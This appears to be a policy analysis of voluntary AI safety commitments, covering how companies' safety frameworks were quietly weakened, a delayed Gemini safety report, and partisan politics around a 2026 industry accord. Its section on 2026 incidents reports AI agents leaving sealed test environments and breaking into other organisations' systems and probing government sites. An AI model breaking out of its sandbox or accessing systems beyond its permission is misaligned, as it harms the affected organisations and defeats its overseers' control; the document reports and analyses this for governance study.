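The scores are for the end of 2024, before the change of administration in Washington and the incidents of 2026. Disclosure seems to have got worse since then. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports a decline after an initial improvement, citing the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they reveal about their models.

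### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it only requires seeing whether the document exists. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original 16 signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publication.

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework, according to the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu still counted 12 in September 2026. METR lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A generous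 count that includes these two gives 14. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework when Zhang and colleagues checked, but neither had some companies in France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

The dates Zhu collected give a rough idea of what the agreement changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the agreement can't have caused those. Naver and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024, Magic before it had signed. The other seven frameworks came out between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit.

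That cluster is fairly good evidence that the agreement led some companies to write a document they would otherwise have written later or not at all. The deadline seems to have been much of the reason, since the count did not rise in the 19 months after the summit.

### What the frameworks commit a company to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 documents against 65 criteria. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it left out and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher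 than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first and two others reviewed the results.

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, Nvidia and xAI 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

These scores look very low partly because the standard is so high. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. A more useful comparison is with a framework that combines the best provision any of the 12 companies had on each criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their rivals.

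The Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds for the risks they would consider intolerable. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The companies relied mostly on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". A company could therefore keep its promise to publish a framework and still decide later what the framework required. No company committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The terms Anthropic gave METR in October 2026 went further than any of these texts.

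Several frameworks also contain promises that depend on what other companies do. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, since its own model would then add little risk. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but Stelling and colleagues warn that if all the leading companies have one, a single company that lowers its standards gives the others permission to follow.

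Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A careful company can also score badly because its document is short. By September 2026, half of the 12 companies, including Anthropic, had replaced the version the study scored.

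### Two frameworks that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which let them compare versions. In February 2025 xAI's draft committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version that became a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency became "may notify".

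The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The version xAI published in August no longer contained the thresholds.

Google DeepMind made similar changes in September 2025. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but the new version refers only to "historical rates". An "appropriate governance function" replaced three named internal councils with a role in oversight. The company had promised to update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, but now says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

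These changes are clear cases of dilution, but they don't establish that the companies became less careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could tighten its internal procedures while simplifying its public text, and an outsider who sees only the text wouldn't know about the tighter procedures.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked how much a reader would learn about such changes from the company's own account of them, which may be a list of changes, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). For each of the 12 frameworks, Zhu collected every public version that could still be found, then traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

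A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Moving from "will" to "may" is material, and rewording at the same strength isn't. Zhu then put each material change into one of three groups:

- **Announced:** a reader of the account would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta's list of changes states that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
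- **Partially announced:** the account names the commitment or its general area, but leaves out the direction or substance. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework. It had in fact gone from a review every six months to one every 12.
- **Silent:** the account gives no sign of the change. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and included neither fact in its 12-item list.

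The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate counts them as announced. Suppose a company makes ten material changes to its commitments, and its account identifies five, mentions only the general area of three and omits two. Its strict rate is (3 + 2)/10, or 50%, and its lenient rate is 2/10, or 20%.

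Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account that Zhu could score, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as well as omissions, is 252/392, or 64%, while the lenient rate counts only omissions and is 118/392, or 30%.

These rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company rewrites a passage containing three commitments and mentions only one of them, Zhu counts two silent changes, although a reader would know where to look. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

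The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. Zhu left them out of the rate because there was nothing to compare the changes with. That is defensible, but it excludes the least forthcoming company. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

### Mostly weaker, and less often announced

Across all 12 pairs, 306 of the material changes affected existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that were partly stronger and partly weaker as weakenings. Without these mixed cases, the figure is 70%.

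The 75% excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. If those count as changes, the share of weakenings falls to just under half. Whether a framework became weaker overall depends on which commitments were removed and which were added, since even ten new promises to write reports may not make up for losing one promise to stop.

On the strict test, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient test, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but with weakenings they more often named the area without saying that the new text required less. The statistical evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the statistical test treats every change as independent, while changes in the same revision share an author and an account.

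Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for why lists of changes are incomplete. The people who write them may know only about the changes they intended, in which case the omissions would show no particular bias. Or the organisation may describe itself more favourably to outsiders than its conduct warrants, in which case it would mostly leave out changes that weaken its promises. The pattern of omissions fits the second explanation better. Zhu does not conclude that the omissions are deliberate, since the writers may just be keen on the new features they have added.

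The results by company vary a good deal:

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Share of changed existing commitments that weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
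| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 88 | no account | no account | 65% |

Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company explained that decision in an account of more than 14,000 words, and Zhu counts the removal as announced. Anthropic did not mention in the account that it had also removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. An earlier loosening, in October 2024, attracted less notice. Anthropic replaced the broad pause commitment of 2023 with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and did not identify the change in its account of that revision. A narrower promise to pause training remained in place until 2026.

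Anthropic is also the only company in the study that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five revisions. The table leaves these out, which makes Anthropic's record look worse than it is. Zhu traced one of them and found five material changes, all marked. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026.

Google DeepMind mostly weakened existing commitments in its September 2025 revision and mostly strengthened them in April 2026, so a framework can regain some of its lost strength. On the strict test, the company identified 11 of the 17 strengthenings in its accounts of the two revisions, but none of the 23 weakenings. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones.

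### How the coding was done

Only Zhu and a set of AI models classified the changes. Claude models from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first coding and all the reliability checks. In the first round, Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 of them. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested, so no independent human has confirmed the results.

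In the checks, the models agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened the commitment, but less well on whether the company had announced it. This suggests that the announcement numbers are less reliable. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu's announcement codes at about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

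When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that a reader of the account would miss the substance of most changes therefore looks fairly safe, but the exact share of changes that companies left out altogether looks uncertain.

### Why the wording gets weaker

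None of these studies isolates the effect of press criticism or political attack. Wang and colleagues scored companies at a single date, and Stelling and colleagues compared versions for only two companies. Zhu followed the frameworks over time but did not record what critics or politicians were doing when each company revised its framework. Only seven companies have issued a new version, so it would be hard to separate the effect of an attack from the effects of other events in the same months.

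It may be sensible to weaken some promises. Naver used to plan a new assessment every quarter, or sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold. It replaced this with criteria based on context, use and impact, which Zhu codes as weaker. But a model's general performance is a crude guide to how dangerous it is, and Naver's new criteria may be a better one. Companies would also have a reason to promise less if they could never relax a badly chosen promise.

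The companies that gave reasons mostly cited rivals and regulators. Anthropic cited collective action problems when it dropped its pause commitment, as Zhang and colleagues report. OpenAI announced a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Microsoft said it made its reviews less frequent to align with regulatory obligations. These explanations are weak evidence against political pressure as a cause, because a company that had given in to politicians would be unlikely to say so in a list of changes. xAI gave no reason for its missing thresholds, which are harder to explain as the result of learning because its own model had just exceeded them.

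Public pressure can also protect a promise by making it harder to weaken, but only if somebody notices the change. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a revised text at the same web address and under the same version number, so a reader who had downloaded the first file would have had no reason to look for a second. The revision narrowed the framework's coverage from models that matched or exceeded the best available to only those that exceeded them.

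The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies in its AI Policy Watchtower, including edits the companies did not announce. Such a log helps others notice a breach sooner, but someone still has to work out which edits matter. The Anthropic redline that Zhu traced marks 15 passages. Nine of them produced the five material changes, and Anthropic published nothing that showed the direction of two of those changes.

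## What press criticism does to an agreement

An outsider who finds a broken promise still has to make the company care about it. A newspaper or campaign group has to publish the breach, and readers have to recognise it as a broken promise and not just as bad news about AI. The company can then dispute the charge, rewrite the promise, disclose less next time or correct its conduct, and only the last of these clearly helps the agreement.

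Finding a breach requires evidence that the company doesn't control. A missing document is the easiest breach to find, because anyone can look for it. Whether a company tested a model properly before release is much harder to find out, unless somebody else was supposed to take part in the testing. The British government's testers, for example, knew in 2024 whether developers had sent them the models promised at Bletchley Park.

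Readers can recognise a breach only if the promise is precise enough to check. A company accused of breaking a vague promise can dispute the charge without saying anything false. A company can also rewrite its own safety framework more easily than a joint text, and it can most easily disclose less where it never promised to disclose anything. Publicity may also have no effect. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the missing access, the government replied that the new agreements from Seoul "speak for themselves".

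### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this with Google's promise under the White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations. Google had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and again in Seoul. On 2 April, Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested the model.

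On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". But TIME points out that Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier. Google published a model card with a brief section on safety on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added a 17-page document with specific evaluations on 28 April.

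Google's late report was not a clear breach, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. But the White House text requires reports on "all new significant model public releases", and neither text exempts experimental releases, so Google's "experimental" label is a weak defence. That spring, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". This was a better excuse, because the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

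PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on frontier development, relied on a different promise, the eighth Seoul commitment, under which companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess the risks. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, it accuses Google of explicitly violating this commitment, but of violating only the spirit of the first, on assessing risks before deployment. Google's first model card didn't mention external testing. The update of 28 April mentioned external testers without naming them, and further reports up to June still didn't say who they were or whether governments had taken part. Google's refusal to answer a direct question is hard to reconcile with any reading of a promise to explain, even if the eighth commitment asks only for a general explanation and not one for every model, as Google could have argued.

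PauseAI called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters for 30 June, and its volunteers emailed their MPs. On 29 August it published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which lists 63 signatories from British parliaments and assemblies. The signatories asked Google to accept that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say for each release which agencies and outside groups had tested the model and when.

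Google disputed the charge. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a spokesperson told Fortune the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those it made in Seoul. But Google also gave TIME much of the missing information. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers and said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, though only after the release.

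This was arguably worse than a late model card, since a test that starts after release can't inform the decision to release. But it may not have broken the agreement. Signatories promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the text mentions their home governments, which for Google means the US government. The letter therefore helped bring out facts but didn't clearly establish a breach.

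xAI had a worse record than Google, having published no safety report for Grok 4. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group focused on Google because of its proximity. Campaigners with few resources have to pick a target, but if they pick the nearest company, those with worse records face less pressure.

### What Google did next

Google handled its next major release better. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It referred readers to a model card, named the same three outside testers and said that the UK institute had received early access. Google called this release a "preview" but no longer treated such a label as a reason to wait. In December, Google expanded its partnership with the institute.

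The documents disclosed less than the announcement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that "specialist independent groups" tested a similar, earlier version of the model, but doesn't name them. A commenter on thezvi's blog objected that known testers could have confirmed the basic facts in public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives results for each severe risk and reports that the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, but doesn't mention outside testers. It refers readers to the report on the older model for more detail.

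Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, at first only for a group of trusted cyber defenders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Google's main safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), is dated 13 October. A model that only selected defenders can use is not publicly accessible, so the gap of about two weeks may not be a lapse by the parliamentarians' own definition, though it looks like a smaller version of the 2025 one.

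The safety report for Argon is 217 pages long and has a section on independent external testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomed the length but found many scores impossible to interpret. He also noticed that Google switched which older models it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. A company criticized for publishing too little can thus publish more without making its safety much easier to judge.

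The letter probably contributed to the improvement, because Google's November announcement included the kind of information the parliamentarians had asked for, but there are other possible explanations. Google already had a model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter. The Gemini 3 Pro report also refers to "systemic risk", the term in the EU's rules for the most capable models, so some of the new detail may have been a response to those rules. In the same three months that its reporting improved, Google also loosened several promises in its safety framework, in a revision that Google DeepMind's own list of versions dates to 22 September 2025.

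### The incidents of 2026

Anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report, but few people outside the companies could have discovered that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's disclosure in July was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported an attack on its systems on 16 July. According to OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Keeping quiet would have been risky because Hugging Face was already looking for the attacker. OpenAI did go beyond admitting the attack by letting METR investigate. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

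Anthropic's case is a better test of whether a company will volunteer bad news. PBS reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It found three cases in which the models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

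Neither Anthropic nor the targets had discovered the breaches until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) says that two of the three companies hadn't noticed. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that had given the models internet access. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on Monday 27 July and published its account that Thursday, without naming the victims.

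Anthropic searched for the cases because of a rival's disclosure, not because the press had exposed it, and without that search they might never have come out. Once Anthropic had told the victims, any of them could have gone public, so publishing quickly was also prudent. Going second may have helped too, because a company looks less careless when another has already admitted such an incident.

Google confirmed a case of its own only after a newspaper had reported it, so outsiders first learned of the incident from the press. Google therefore gets less credit for candour than Anthropic does. The order of events doesn't show that Google meant to hide the incident, since a company may still be investigating when a reporter calls.

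It is also hard to say which promise any of these companies had broken. The 2023 commitments required them to test models for hacking ability, and the Seoul commitments required them to assess and reduce severe risks, but neither contained a plain promise that a model under test would stay out of other people's systems. Newspapers covered the incidents as alarming accidents. That kind of coverage puts pressure on the whole industry but doesn't identify which signatory broke its word.

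### Did the coverage lead to the Accord?

Two months after the first disclosures, the Accord's signatories agreed that their controls should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that the Accord came after OpenAI's models had left their test environment and Amodei had warned about losing control of AI.

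The Accord came after the press coverage, but that doesn't show that the coverage caused it. Some of the demand for joint action was older. Anthropic had called in early June for a coordinated way to pause. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that on 14 July Hassabis proposed an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Hugging Face had not yet announced the attack, so the coverage can't explain his proposal. Reports on the Accord's origins trace it to Zuckerberg's conversation at a state dinner, though the incidents could still have made him or the other signatories more willing to agree.

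The clause on unintended hacking is the best evidence that the incidents had an effect, because it closely matches them and has no counterpart in the earlier agreements. The evidence that they influenced the rest of the Accord is mostly the Accord's date. The effect of the coverage also can't be separated from the effect of the incidents themselves, because a company that discovers its model has broken into a stranger's network has reasons to want better controls even if no journalist hears of it.

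### What exposure costs, and who pays

Research on other industries suggests that publicity can change behaviour a great deal. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases that the US workplace safety regulator began issuing in 2009 about employers with serious violations. The regulator issued them when the penalty was above a cutoff, so Johnson compared what happened around workplaces just above and just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. The regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

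Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal law required them to report on water quality to their customers. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports directly, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% as a result.

Effects this large are unlikely to carry over to voluntary AI agreements. Both studies involved a legal standard and mandatory inspections or tests that produced the evidence, so nobody had to argue about whether a violation had occurred, whereas Google could dispute whether it had committed one. Johnson's result suggests looking for benefits at companies other than the one the press criticized, but xAI's report on Grok 4 was missing months after the coverage of Google's missing card.

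Bad publicity also hurts a company more when someone with power is likely to act on it. In the spring of 2025 few people in power were likely to, and Google faced little beyond embarrassment. Nolan and Kahn note that the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and that Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit to put growth ahead of safety. TIME adds that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI.

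In the repeated game, a reputational loss of 2 for breaking the promise lowered the bar, the lowest d at which a company keeps its word, from 0.5 to 0.25. That assumed that exposure was certain. If the chance of exposure is p, the average payoff from breaking the promise is 10 − 2p, and the condition becomes

d ≥ (3 − 2p)/(6 − 2p).

The bar is 0.40 at a 50% chance of exposure and about 0.48 at 10%, which is hardly better than having no press coverage. These numbers are again only illustrative, but harsh headlines seem to do little if companies don't expect to get caught.

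A company can lower its own p by publishing less, which is the main reason to think exposure puts open companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic made headlines because it searched its records, and a rival that never searched would have had nothing to announce. xAI was likewise left out of Zhu's silent revision rate because it said nothing about its revisions. If openness harms a company in every period even when it keeps its promises, and the company can avoid that harm by staying quiet, press coverage makes the agreement harder to sustain, just as a political attack on loyal signatories does.

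So far, the coverage doesn't seem to have stopped the companies from disclosing incidents. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident ("OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules", September 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites ("OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...", Associated Press, September 2026). But these are only the cases that became public, and they would not include a company that had learned to keep quiet.

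In the Gemini case, by contrast, Google got into trouble for saying too little. The missing model card became a story because people expected one at release, whereas nobody expected a report on break-ins that nobody knew about. Public exposure is therefore more likely to reward openness when companies have promised to publish a particular document by a particular date, even if they have nothing to report. The December deadlines improve on the September text in this respect, since each signatory has to announce a process for its internal controls by the end of the month. But the auditors' findings go to the company's board, and if the board withholds a bad one, the press can't point to a missing document.

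## Partisan attack and changes of government

Politicians can put more pressure on a company than the press can. They can abandon an agreement that an earlier government arranged, persuade their voters that companies cooperating on safety are political opponents, or take contracts away from a company whose safety rules they dislike.

### When the sponsor leaves office

In 2023 the Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" (quoted in Wang et al.). It could do little more than that. After it left office on 20 January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but didn't formally undo the companies' commitments. It had little reason to, since the commitments required nothing of the new government and nobody was enforcing them. No comprehensive federal law has replaced them, so they still nominally apply.

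It is harder to tell whether the companies took the commitments less seriously after the change of government. Wang and colleagues' scores stop just before the inauguration. Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the general decline in disclosure came later, and both are consistent with companies losing interest once the administration that sponsored the commitments had left office.

The Seoul commitments suggest the opposite. Seven companies published safety frameworks in February 2025, within a month of the inauguration, and five of them (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) were American. But the Seoul promise had a deadline, and it still had a sponsor in the British government that took office in July 2024, which continued to add signatories. This small sample suggests that a change of government most harms promises that have no deadline and depend on officials asking about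 them.

### From rejecting guardrails to hosting the Accord

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In mid-September, just after Amodei's essay on pacing, Trump rejected guardrails. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president ("Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs", September 2026). About two weeks later he signed the AI Responsibility Accord.

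This reversal was smaller than it looks, because Trump had objected to the government restraining AI companies, and the Accord leaves the restraining to the companies. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that he called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing". Crowell & Moring describe the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, which had the government itself looking at models. Trump also issued two executive orders on the day of the signing, but neither gave the Accord legal force. In one he told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in the other he revamped a government website.

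Trump's sponsorship probably makes the Accord sturdier while he is in office, because a Republican who attacks the companies for cooperating on safety is also attacking something the president signed. The administration met with the signatories two months later and agreed on dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the two sides also used the meeting to repeat the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The administration therefore benefited too, because the companies publicly supported its position.

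The weakness is that Trump's term ends in January 2029. In the repeated game, cooperation is harder to sustain when the end date is known. If every company were sure that the Accord would end with his term, none would face later consequences for breaking it in the last period. Each would then expect the others to break it, so keeping it in the period before would bring no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the present. In practice the end is less certain, because a successor might keep the Accord and the companies could continue it without any president, since all four layers of control sit inside the companies or report to their boards. But a company that signed mainly to please Trump will have less reason to pay for an auditor once he has left office or lost interest.

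His sponsorship also weakens the threat of a law. Baker Botts note that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of self-policing, and a company that expects no law has less to fear if the Accord collapses. Some threat remains, since Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the president's AI task force, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. But Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors, which is close to the accusation David Sacks had been making for a year.

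### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks was Trump's White House AI adviser and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which openly supports him, collects many of his statements about Anthropic. In May 2025 he agreed that loss of control over AI and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but said that Anthropic exaggerated them and had an agenda. By October he was calling that agenda a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and saying it threatened start-ups.

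Sacks's targets changed over the following year. In July 2026 he defended open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He argued that calling the Chinese ones tainted by intellectual property theft would scare American developers away from building on them (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In August he attacked a proposed regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, and attributed the idea to Amodei and Hassabis. He said it would be a government agency in disguise, with models queuing for approval, and called it a "DMV for AI" after the offices that issue driving licences. In a clip circulating on 1 December, he said that training an AI to see itself as a being with moral status was a "recipe for Frankenstein".

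Sacks's post of 13 September matters most for voluntary agreements because it deals with slowing down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), also sympathetic, reprints it. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said they should stop asking for an approval process or for antitrust relief to "form a cartel". He argued that making their preferred rules a condition of slowing down would show it was all a bid for regulatory capture.

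Sacks is right that a company can slow itself down without permission, and Anthropic did so in November. His case that this should be easy is less convincing, because it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI being so far ahead that no one else matters, whereas Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it", but an agreement between competitors to hold back a product raises antitrust concerns.

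He added that slowing down would earn the companies goodwill. Freedom Bunker published its collection of his accusations the day after Anthropic announced its delay, so the delay doesn't seem to have earned the company much goodwill from its fiercest critics. Freedom Bunker is only one partisan site, though, and Sacks himself may see the delay differently.

### Who can afford an audit?

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column defending Sacks, gives the clearest version of the economic argument behind the capture charge. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. A $5 million annual audit would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 25% for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, so it falls mostly on the companies with the most customers. The column concludes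 that Anthropic wants audits because they would hurt its rivals more than they would hurt Anthropic.

This is a good argument against some laws but a poor one against a voluntary agreement, because a start-up that doesn't sign the Accord takes on none of its obligations and may even gain an advantage over the companies that do. A law could also exempt small developers. According to the column, a federal approval process "keyed to model size" would favour Anthropic over start-ups, but such a threshold would exempt every start-up that trains only small models. It would burden start-ups trying to reach the frontier, as well as Meta, the competitor most at risk in the column's account. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the Accord himself, so he presumably didn't think its controls would ruin Meta.

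Amodei has responded to such charges mostly by asking for rules that would bind Anthropic too. In an essay described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he called for frontier models to undergo compulsory testing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and for the government to block the release of those that fail. He claimed that many of these measures have "a common-sense appeal across the political spectrum". Axios predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance.

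The reply doesn't settle the matter, because a company that already does the testing loses least when testing becomes compulsory. But a rule that favours Anthropic can also be good for the public, so showing that a company would profit from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

### The same suspicion from the left

Critics on the left share much of Sacks's distrust but want the opposite remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (*The New Republic*), Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

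Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that to apply for a job there eventually. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money comes from people with a stake in the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

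The Enron comparison is useful, but it also counts against Karpf's own remedy. American law already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, so a legal duty to hire an auditor was not enough. Who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether anyone inspects the auditor's work, matter more. The Accord is weaker than bank supervision on those points because each signatory hires its own auditor, who reports to its board.

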